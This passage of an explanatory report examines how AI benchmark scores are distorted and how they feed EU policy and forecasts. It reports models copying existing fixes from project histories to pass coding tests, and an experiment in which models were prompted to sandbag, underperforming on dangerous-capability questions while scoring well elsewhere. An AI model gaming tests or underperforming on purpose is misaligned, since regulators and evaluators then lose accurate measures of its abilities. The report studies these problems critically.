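Models could also look up answers during the test. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This kind of leak can happen even when the answers weren't in the training data, and testers can prevent it by removing the history.

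The programming-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix for 63 percent of the tasks it solved, according to a blog post by the software company Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked access to the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score would have fallen to about 32 percent if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer, so it could apparently solve most of them itself.

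### Does secrecy help?

Keeping questions private is the obvious defence against leaks. FrontierMath allows a partial test of whether privacy matters, because Epoch AI withholds some of the solutions from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI can see.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52 percent on the visible part of Tiers 1–3 and 42 percent on the withheld part. On Tier 4, it scored 25 percent on the visible problems and 55 percent on the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no clear sign of a leak. However, the comparison used version 1 of the benchmark, and faulty problems may have lowered one score in each pair more than the other.

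Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, asked whether private benchmarks take longer to saturate. They compared the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and found that 29 no longer separated them well. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, though the effect of age was modest.

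The sample had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so a single private test could shift the private group's rate by 25 percentage points. The study therefore can't rule out a sizeable benefit from secrecy. A private test that saturates quickly also wouldn't show that secrecy had failed, because models may actually have become good at the task.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and Epoch AI took about a year and a half to discover how many were faulty. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, but developers could also train their models on them. One compromise is to publish a random sample of the questions for outsiders to check and keep the rest private for scoring. The sample's error rate then gives an estimate for the hidden questions, provided both groups went through the same review.

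## How the figures reach policy

Officials seldom run AI tests themselves. They usually learn the results from a company's announcement, a chart or a briefing, and each retelling can leave out the test conditions, the people the model was compared with or the margin of error. The figure may then influence budgets and laws that long outlast the model it describes.

### "Now we expect this to happen already next year"

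In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), gave a speech about the EU's next long-term budget. She said that when the EU negotiated the current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

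She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90 percent of its money in advance, and the flexible part is worth less than 4 percent. She gave AI and natural disasters as examples of changes that nobody could plan for.

Three months earlier, in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) in Paris, she had attributed the same forecast to unnamed outsiders, saying that "some expect" such models within a year. In May she said "we" instead of "some", presenting the forecast as the Commission's own.

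The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used a freedom-of-information request to find out where the forecast came from. The Commission pointed to statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Combs (2025) in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. The speech cites no test, gives no source for the 2050 date and doesn't define "human reasoning", so nobody could check the forecast against a score.

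On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. The letter had 73 signatures according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces part of the letter, which calls the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and its sources "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

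The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. Its spokesperson told RTÉ that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). A post on the forum LessWrong, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, had similarly interpreted the speech as a general shift towards earlier dates.

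Her claim grew stronger as others retold it. She had said "approach", and the letter kept that sense by describing AI as "nearing human reasoning", but MLex's summary of the letter described AI as reaching human-level reasoning. The Commission denied having predicted human-level AI, which was also a stronger claim than hers. The Commission's account fits the purpose of the speech better than it fits her sentence, because "we expect this to happen already next year" is a forecast.

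#### The forecast at the end of 2026

The year she named is almost over, and the forecast has held up well. On problems with checkable answers, AI has matched or exceeded human reasoning. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra cleared nearly all of the unfamiliar puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its notes. But models still made mistakes with furniture manuals in May 2026, so the forecast would look worse if "human reasoning" meant never failing at something easy.

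The letter was therefore wrong to call the statement inaccurate, at least as a forecast about reasoning. Its complaint about the sources is harder to dismiss. The heads of AI companies see models that outsiders don't, and their financial interest doesn't make their forecasts false, but it is a good reason to ask someone else as well. The Commission's account mentions no independent scientist.

Two of the letter's signatories, Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, argue that such statements cost taxpayers money. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and a German minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. Wildberger specified no task or group of people, so his statement leaves out even more detail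 from the evidence than von der Leyen's did.

Their examples of spending are weaker. The Commission expects its in-house text generator to cost about €7 million over three years, which is small for a body of its size. It paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services, but did so between 2020 and 2024, before the speech. The EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity is a more serious commitment, and a forecast of AI's abilities could matter a great deal to it. But the need for data centres also depends on how much people use AI, which can't be predicted from a forecast about reasoning alone.

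The case for a flexible budget rested on uncertainty about what would happen, so it didn't require the forecast. "Some company heads expect this next year, though other experts disagree" would have supported it better than a date stated with confidence.

In September 2026, von der Leyen again relied on company heads, this time to argue for caution. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she told the European Parliament they "have told us that it is time to slow down" on self-improving models. She added that if the people developing the technology thought so, the EU should too. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other countries.

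Amodei had called for a slowdown four days earlier, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly opposed it the day before the speech, so company heads were less united than she implied. The accusation of marketing is also less convincing here, because a slowdown would delay products. A slowdown might still suit the leading companies, because rivals would have less chance of catching up if everyone slowed down together.

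### A chart with people at zero

Charts can also leave out the details of a test. In 2021 the AI researcher Douwe Kiela and colleagues published a figure showing how quickly AI was overtaking people on well-known benchmarks, and *Science* and other publications used it. Two years later the researchers called it "hopelessly outdated" and released new versions in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. Our World in Data, a website of statistics on global problems, adapted these for its chart *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. Stanford University's annual AI Index report has used a similar chart.

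The chart puts every test on one scale:

100 × (s − h) / (h − s₀).

Here s is an AI system's score, h is the human score, and s₀ is the best AI score in the paper that introduced the test. The formula converts s₀ to −100 and h to 0. If AI began at 40 percent on a test where people score 90 percent, a later score of 65 percent gives 100 × (65 − 90)/(90 − 40), or −50, which means AI has closed half of the original gap.

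When a line crosses zero, some AI system has scored higher than the human figure for that test. Whether and when that happens depends heavily on where the human figure came from. The paper that introduced MMLU, the 57-subject test, estimated expert accuracy at 89.8 percent and reported 48.9 percent for its best model. With those numbers, Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0 percent comes out at +0.5. When Gemini Ultra gave only its single most likely answer, it scored 84.0 percent, which comes out at −14. If the human figure had been the crowd workers' 34.5 percent, AI would have been ahead from the start.

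The line doesn't show whether the lead is larger than the margin of error. Each line follows the best result on its own test, so the chart also doesn't show that one system can do everything on it. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits may be no use for anything else.

#### From a test to an ability

Our World in Data also replaces the names of the tests with names of abilities. This makes the chart much easier to read, but the new names are broader than the tests.

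| Test | What it contains | Name on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Handwriting recognition |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Math problem-solving |
| HellaSwag | Short scenes to continue | Predictive reasoning |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | General knowledge tests |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks on which earlier models did worse than people | Complex reasoning |

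The test behind the "math problem-solving" line covers only grade-school word problems, but a minister who sees the line near zero could reasonably conclude that AI is about as good as people at mathematics in general. Our World in Data explains each change of name on the page and keeps "test scores" in the title, so a careful reader of the page can trace the claim back to the test, though someone who sees only a screenshot in a slide deck can't.

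#### Where the chart understates AI

The scale leaves little room above zero. On MMLU, with the figures above, even a perfect score would be only +25. The lines flatten soon after they pass the human level because the test runs out of questions that the best systems get wrong. This can be mistaken for a sign that AI stops improving once it matches people.

The AI Index had this problem in 2022. In Stanford HAI's interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a member of the Index's team said most of the benchmarks had shown minimal progress that year. The best accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in pictures, had risen by only 0.1 percentage points from 91 percent. Yet Contextual AI described the same period as one of "relentless progress in what AI can do".

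Slopes are also hard to compare. Suppose people score 90 percent on two tests, and AI began at 80 percent on one and 10 percent on the other. A gain of 5 percentage points on each test moves the first line by 50 units and the second by about 6, so the steeper line doesn't mean AI is learning the first ability faster.

The chart's biggest problem in late 2026 is that it is out of date. Its data end in 2023. Our World in Data last updated it in April 2024, and the next update is due on December 17, 2026. An official who used it this autumn would have seen no data on o1 or any later reasoning model.

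*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human baselines to the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a score of 2.54 on that kind of scale means nothing to most readers. The Lab plans to add more kinds of difficulty, including the messiness of real work, partly to make clear that models don't exceed experts in every respect.

### When a score triggers a duty

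A misleading chart may sway a policy, and some laws also give test results a direct role. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

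Benchmarks and the amount of computation used in training are two ways to decide whether a model belongs in that class. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Enforcement began in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the risks the Commission has in mind include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI.

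The definition compares a model with other models, so a claim such as "PhD-level" doesn't directly help decide whether a model meets it. Saturation matters more, because if the leading model scores 96 percent on a test and a much weaker one scores 95, the test can't show which of them is among the most advanced.

Seven researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, have warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks, though the views are their own. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024. It groups the problems under nine headings, ranging from poor documentation and weak construct validity to commercial pressure, gaming and risks that nobody has thought to test for.

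An AI system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays was instead detecting the drain that doctors insert to treat them. GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that had appeared online before September 5, 2021, but none added later. In another study, only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to repeat the results.

The review can't show how common such faults are. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critiques, followed the references, and kept papers whose main subject was the limitations of benchmarks, so their search would miss tests that work well. The studies also predate most of the models and benchmarks of 2026.

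They conclude that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances that policymakers want. They ask for standard methods of judging which benchmarks deserve trust, and don't propose abandoning benchmarks.

#### The harmful error depends on the rule

The AI Act uses benchmarks in two ways that give developers opposite incentives. For high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants, a high score helps to show that the product is accurate and robust, so the developer wants one. Leaked test questions could let a bad product pass. When a model is assessed for systemic risk, a high score can bring extra duties, so the developer may prefer a low one.

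Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous abilities while still doing well on harmless ones. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but not that any company has done it to avoid regulation. Honest testers can also get scores that are far too low. This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, where two memory settings nearly tripled the score. An error that large on a test of dangerous abilities could leave a model without safeguards it needs.

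The computation threshold avoids some of these problems, since a company can't lower the figure by choosing a poor prompt. But Eriksson and colleagues point out that newer methods get more ability out of less training, so a capable model could fall below the threshold. Using both measures makes sense because they fail for different reasons.

Regulators also need access to the models, because without it they have to take developers' figures largely on trust. In May 2026 the Commission welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to do the same for Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

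#### Developers' own thresholds

Several leading developers have written safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. If a company's tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, it is supposed to add safeguards, such as stricter filters and better protection against theft of the model.

Nobody can ethically test whether a novice could build such a weapon, so companies use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. These substitutes are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that fails basic virology questions, even with good tools and many attempts, is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, but the virology test and the trial with novices showed that passing doesn't settle whether a model would help.

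Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

A threshold can build in that caution. Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model that scores 50 percent or more on 200 questions. A model that scores 46 percent would be exempt, although its 95 percent range runs from about 39 to 53. If the rule instead exempted a model only when the top of its range was below 50, the model would need to score about 43 percent or less. With 800 questions, about 46.5 percent would be low enough, so the company would have a reason to run a larger test.

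### Acting before the figure is right

Whether to act on a doubtful figure depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose safeguards cost €1 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause €50 million of damage. If the safeguards always work, they are worth their price when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 percent. If they work only half the time, the threshold rises to 4 percent.

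Even a poor test can help with such a decision. Imagine that 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also 30 percent of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 14 percent.

Most of the alarms are false, but safeguards are still worthwhile for every flagged model. A model that the test doesn't flag has about a 0.7 percent chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to go without safeguards.

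If a weak harness or sandbagging caused the test to catch only 40 percent of the dangerous models, the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous would rise to 4.3 percent, and a pass would no longer justify skipping the safeguards. The test can still be useful for this decision if it raises many false alarms, but not if it misses many dangerous models.

Real decisions lack such neat numbers, and the example leaves out the harm that false alarms do. Rules that are expensive to follow can keep small companies out of the market, and if officials announce dangers that don't appear, people may not believe the next warning. An inflated figure does the most harm when people use it to justify something hard to reverse, such as replacing experienced staff with a system that can't do their work or building data centres for demand that never comes. In such cases, a government has good reason to insist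 on a trial in real conditions first.

Waiting for researchers to repair the tests also has a drawback, because the models keep changing in the meantime. The corrected version of FrontierMath appeared 19 months after the original, and by then the best score on the main set had risen from 2 percent to 87 percent. A government that waited for the corrected answer key before making any decision about AI and mathematics would have acted only after nearly all of that rise.

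## How the figures enter forecasts

Governments that want to act early depend on forecasts. Forecasters use test scores to settle forecasting questions, to extend trends, and as inputs to models of AI's effects on the world. A fault in a test may make its scores useless for one of these purposes but hardly affect another.

### Questions that a test settles

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, lists what a system must be able to do, since people could otherwise disagree about whether it is "general". A question with the same title on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has an older copy of the terms. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a person. It must also score at least 75 percent in every MMLU subject and solve at least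 90 percent of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each.

Because the terms require a system to pass in every one of the 57 subjects, a low score in one is enough to fail it. If the answer key were wrong for 30 percent of the questions in one subject, a system that knew the subject perfectly would score about 70 percent and fail. The opposite error is also possible, because a developer could train a system that passes the listed tests but can do little else.

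In one snapshot of the Metaculus page, 1,741 people had made forecasts. The median date was July 2032, and the middle half ran from November 2027 to December 2041. Strictly, this is a forecast of when a system will pass these particular tests.

Narrower questions leave less to argue about. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) asks for the top score on Humanity's Last Exam that the Center for AI Safety's dashboard shows at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day. In February the top score was 38.3 percent. The answer will be clear, but a better model won't count if the dashboard doesn't list it.

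Forecasting questions that don't involve a test can go wrong in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and members of the public. It asked what percentage of panelists would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030. The experts' average answer was 23 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although the question asked for a share of panelists rather than a probability.

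An answer of 25 percent could mean either that the forecaster is certain a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" or that they see a one-in-four chance that everybody will. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### When the test changes

Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath in June 2026 created a problem for forecasters, because many questions referred to the old version. Murphy and colleagues' panel had agreed to have models tested on the original problems if the set changed. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* instead uses the new version if its difficulty is comparable. Metaculus settled three of the four benchmarks in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* and annulled the part about FrontierMath, without giving a reason on the page.

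The version of a benchmark used to settle a forecast can decide which forecasters win. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the corrected Tier 4. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the old Tier 4 at 40 percent. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the same ability would have earned about 59 percent (0.6 × 98) on the old version. Manifold's traders at one point gave a 4 percent chance to a score of 90 or more and a 15 percent chance to a score in the fifties, and either range could be correct for the same model, depending on the version used.

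The median expert on the panel predicted a score of 75 percent on Tiers 1–3 by the start of 2031. Epoch AI found errors in 43 percent of those problems, so a model that made no mistakes would score about 57 percent on the original set. Under a literal reading of the rules, the forecast would eventually count as too optimistic, even though models have already passed 90 percent on the corrected problems.

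### A forecast of 32 percent and a score of 94

The best-known forecasting miss on FrontierMath involves both versions of the benchmark. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He wrote that he had expected a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

The forecast dates from the period after he joined the expert panel in August 2025, and the panel's question was about version 1 of Tiers 1–3. The 94 percent must be from version 2, because a model would have had to pass most of the faulty problems to get that score on version 1. On the old problems, it would correspond to roughly

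0.57 × 94 = 54 percent.

The correction could therefore explain up to 40 of the 62 points between forecast and result, but perhaps fewer, since models can pass some faulty problems. The other 22 points are a real underestimate by the forecast. AI had already passed the forecast before the correction. GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two parts of version 1 that Epoch AI reported separately average about 50 percent.

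The date of Todd's forecast is less certain. The panel's published question asked about the first day of 2026, 2028 and 2031, not the end of 2026. Todd says he was more bullish than most, but the median expert predicted 31 percent for the first date and 55 percent for the second. Linear interpolation gives 43 percent at the end of 2026, well above Todd's 32 percent. His forecast makes more sense if it was for January 1, 2026, though he may have answered a later survey with other dates. If it was for January 1, the result to compare it with is about 41 percent, also on version 1. The miss would shrink to 9 points, and none of it would come from the correction.

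### Extending a trend

Time horizons are popular with forecasters because they aren't capped at 100 percent. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, relies on them for its central prediction. In the scenario, as the newsletter Understanding AI summarizes it, AI reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself, which leads to superhuman abilities and extremely fast scientific and economic change.

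The calculation starts with METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that models can do. The forecaster chooses a growth rate and the task length that AI would have to handle to replace the best programmers, and works out when models would reach that length. The forecaster then estimates how much AI programmers of that skill would speed up AI research.

Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate, because a horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over m months. AI 2027 drew on METR's finding that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every four months from 2024. It also considered the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last.

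| Assumption | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 11-fold |
| Doubling every 4 months | 64-fold |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less time than the last | About 415-fold |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 15% less time than the last | About 18,000-fold |

A 1-hour horizon would become 11 hours in the first row and about nine years of full-time work in the last.

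The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. If METR's figure were twice the true value, the forecast date would be one doubling time later, which is four or seven months depending on the estimate used. Forecasters can therefore tolerate errors in the time horizon that would make it useless as a description of what a model can do today.

#### Objections to AI 2027

Critics of the scenario object that the accelerating curves do most of the work. With doublings that each take 10 percent less time than the last, the total time for all future doublings is

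4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at a second or a day, so the forecast hardly depends on the measurements of current models.

Defenders reply that the curve has to bend upwards eventually, because an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have no finite horizon. They also argue that going from one-year to two-year tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Both points make some acceleration plausible, but neither shows when it will begin or how sharp it will be.

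Another objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. If AI's time horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor, the forecast date moves later but the growth rate stays the same. If they were 33 times shorter, as in Naam's estimate for OpenAI, AI would need about five extra doublings to reach the same target, which would take about 20 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one. The delay would be longer if the gap widened as tasks got longer.

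So far, the faster trends have been more accurate. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Thirteen months of growth would have brought that to 8 hours at the slow rate and 22 at the fast one, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon was reported to be about a 40-hour working week. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and its January estimate for GPT-5 was higher. Starting from that estimate, the predictions are 13 and 34 hours, both still below the reported figure.

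According to Todd, events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in AI 2027. At that pace, something the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 27 to 34 months. Todd also points out that the scenario described what its authors thought was the most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast. A reader who treats every date in it as a median forecast will therefore judge it too harshly.

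### One scale for many tests

Ordinary benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than time horizons. Todd says one of his mistakes was to assume that a score that had risen from 2 to 4 percent would later rise from 10 to 12, when 10 to 20 was closer. Scores then level off near the top as the benchmark saturates.

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by placing models and tests on a common scale. It assumes that each score follows an S-shaped curve,

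score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how steeply scores rise. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. The table shows four imaginary models on two tests, both with a equal to 1.

| Capability (C) | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
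| 4 | 98% | 73% |

Each model is one step better than the one before, but progress appears to be slowing on the easy test and to have just sped up on the hard one. The common scale also lets researchers compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test, provided enough models in between took both.

Epoch AI fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Before the fit, it adjusts scores for guessing, so that 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options counts as zero. It also adjusts for known errors. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50 percent on the old FrontierMath becomes 50/0.57, or 88 percent, almost the same as the 87 percent that Claude Fable 5 got on the corrected version. Without the adjustment, a forecaster comparing the two scores would have seen a gain of 37 points, nearly all of it due to the new answer key.

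The adjustment works only for known errors and assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem. The index takes each model's highest score across settings, so it reflects the model's best performance. Fourteen of the benchmarks rely on figures from the developers. As with the AGI score, a single number can hide a serious weakness.

METR's time horizons and GDPval are both among the 59 benchmarks in the index, so a forecaster who treats a rise in the index as independent confirmation of a rise in either one is counting the same evidence twice.

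### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark progress for years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest, in which skilled forecasters expected too little progress on MMLU and on a mathematics test called MATH. They underestimated progress again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts expected even less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a similar result from the institute's September 2025 paper, which covered MMLU, MATH and a reading benchmark.

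Todd found the same pattern in the latest period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd predicted that models would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53 percent a year before that date.

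The largest surprise came in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, though formal validation could take several years. The expert panel had come closer, with a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

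These misses aren't independent. Better reasoning models raised scores on all the mathematics and programming tests together, so ten low forecasts may reflect a single mistake. Todd attributes much of his error to doubt about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last.

Experts were also less surprised than their median forecasts suggest. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the FrontierMath score would exceed 41.3 percent at the start of 2026, and it was 40.7 percent. A good forecaster should expect results at least that far above or below the median about half the time.

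#### Forecasts that were too high

Some groups forecast AI progress accurately or expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
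|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is the expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.6% |

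The forecast for SWE-bench Verified looks too optimistic, but OpenAI's later audit found that at least 16 percent of the tasks were faulty, so a score of 88 percent would have required passing some of the faulty tasks.

In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median forecast of 65.7 percent, 25 points above the published score of 40.7 percent. Epoch AI's adjustment for errors in the problems raises that score to 71 percent, so the forecasters may have been about right about the share of sound problems that AI could solve.

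Public AI predictions by famous people have a poor record, by one tally. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest, and only one of the five it has settled came true. In the other four, the forecasters expected too much too soon. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd's assessment of company leaders is more favorable. He found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

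These verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss in the ledger. A manufacturer planning around the deadline would care about the delay, while a government planning for the next decade might not. The ledger also favours bold predictions because it selects highly publicised ones.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date surveyed researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a 2018 paper, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers were learning or following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit alone can't explain the change, because the median date went from 43 years away to 24.

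### From scores to effects

If benchmarks rose faster than most people expected, it is tempting to conclude that AI's effects on the world will also arrive early. That conclusion needs a model of how ability turns into effects. A simple one multiplies the share of work that AI can do by the share of that work for which people use it and by the saving each time. With 40, 25 and 30 percent, the saving across all work is

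0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3 percent.

A benchmark helps to estimate only the 40 percent. If that figure doubles and nothing else changes, the saving doubles from 3 to 6 percent. If the share in use also falls by half because people are slow to trust the new abilities, the saving stays at 3 percent.

Work that AI doesn't speed up can also limit the overall gain in productivity. Suppose a programmer spends 40 percent of her time writing code and 60 percent on reviewing, testing and meetings. Software that writes code ten times as fast makes her 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56, times as productive. Even if writing code took no time, she would be only 1.67 times as productive. A study from October 2026 may have found this effect. According to Ars Technica, which AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes, programming agents led to more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review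 the code.

#### Revenue, jobs and public concern

The 2025 survey allows a direct test of the inference from benchmarks to consequences. Its forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but they erred in both directions on the consequences. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, and public concern about technology was less than a third of the forecast level.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave the companies' combined yearly rate as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the rate was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the later figure gives $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, so correcting the starting point still leaves most of the error.

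A revised estimate also changed the meaning of forecasts about AI at work. Murphy and colleagues showed their panel an estimate that people used generative AI for 2 percent of US work hours. A later version of the underlying study raised the estimate for November 2024 to 4.1 percent. Most forecasters expected about 4 percent by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the result was 5.7. Measured from the revised estimate, the forecast that had looked a little slow implied no growth.

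Revenue continued to beat expectations in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September, when Anthropic was earning at a yearly rate of about $65 billion. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading developers by the end of the year may be too high, and OpenAI's revenue is reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, though it doesn't show how much more they produce with it.

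Forecasts of risk are harder to score. The 2025 forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", and it did. The rating is OpenAI's judgment of what its models could help someone do. The forecasters therefore underestimated the models' ability to help or OpenAI's caution about it, but nobody had observed an increase in actual attacks.

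The cautious forecasts have held up on the broadest outcomes. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. The surge in revenue is consistent with this, because $100 billion a year is less than 0.1 percent of the world's economic output.

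## Ways to check a claim

Officials and forecasters who use a figure can rarely rerun the test behind it. They depend on what the company reported, on whether anyone else repeated the test, and on what happens after someone finds a mistake. The available checks vary in effort, from adding a few sentences to a report to filing a lawsuit.

### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that companies publish with new models. It covers benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but most of it would suit any benchmark. A reviewer gives a report 1 point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise. There are 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20.

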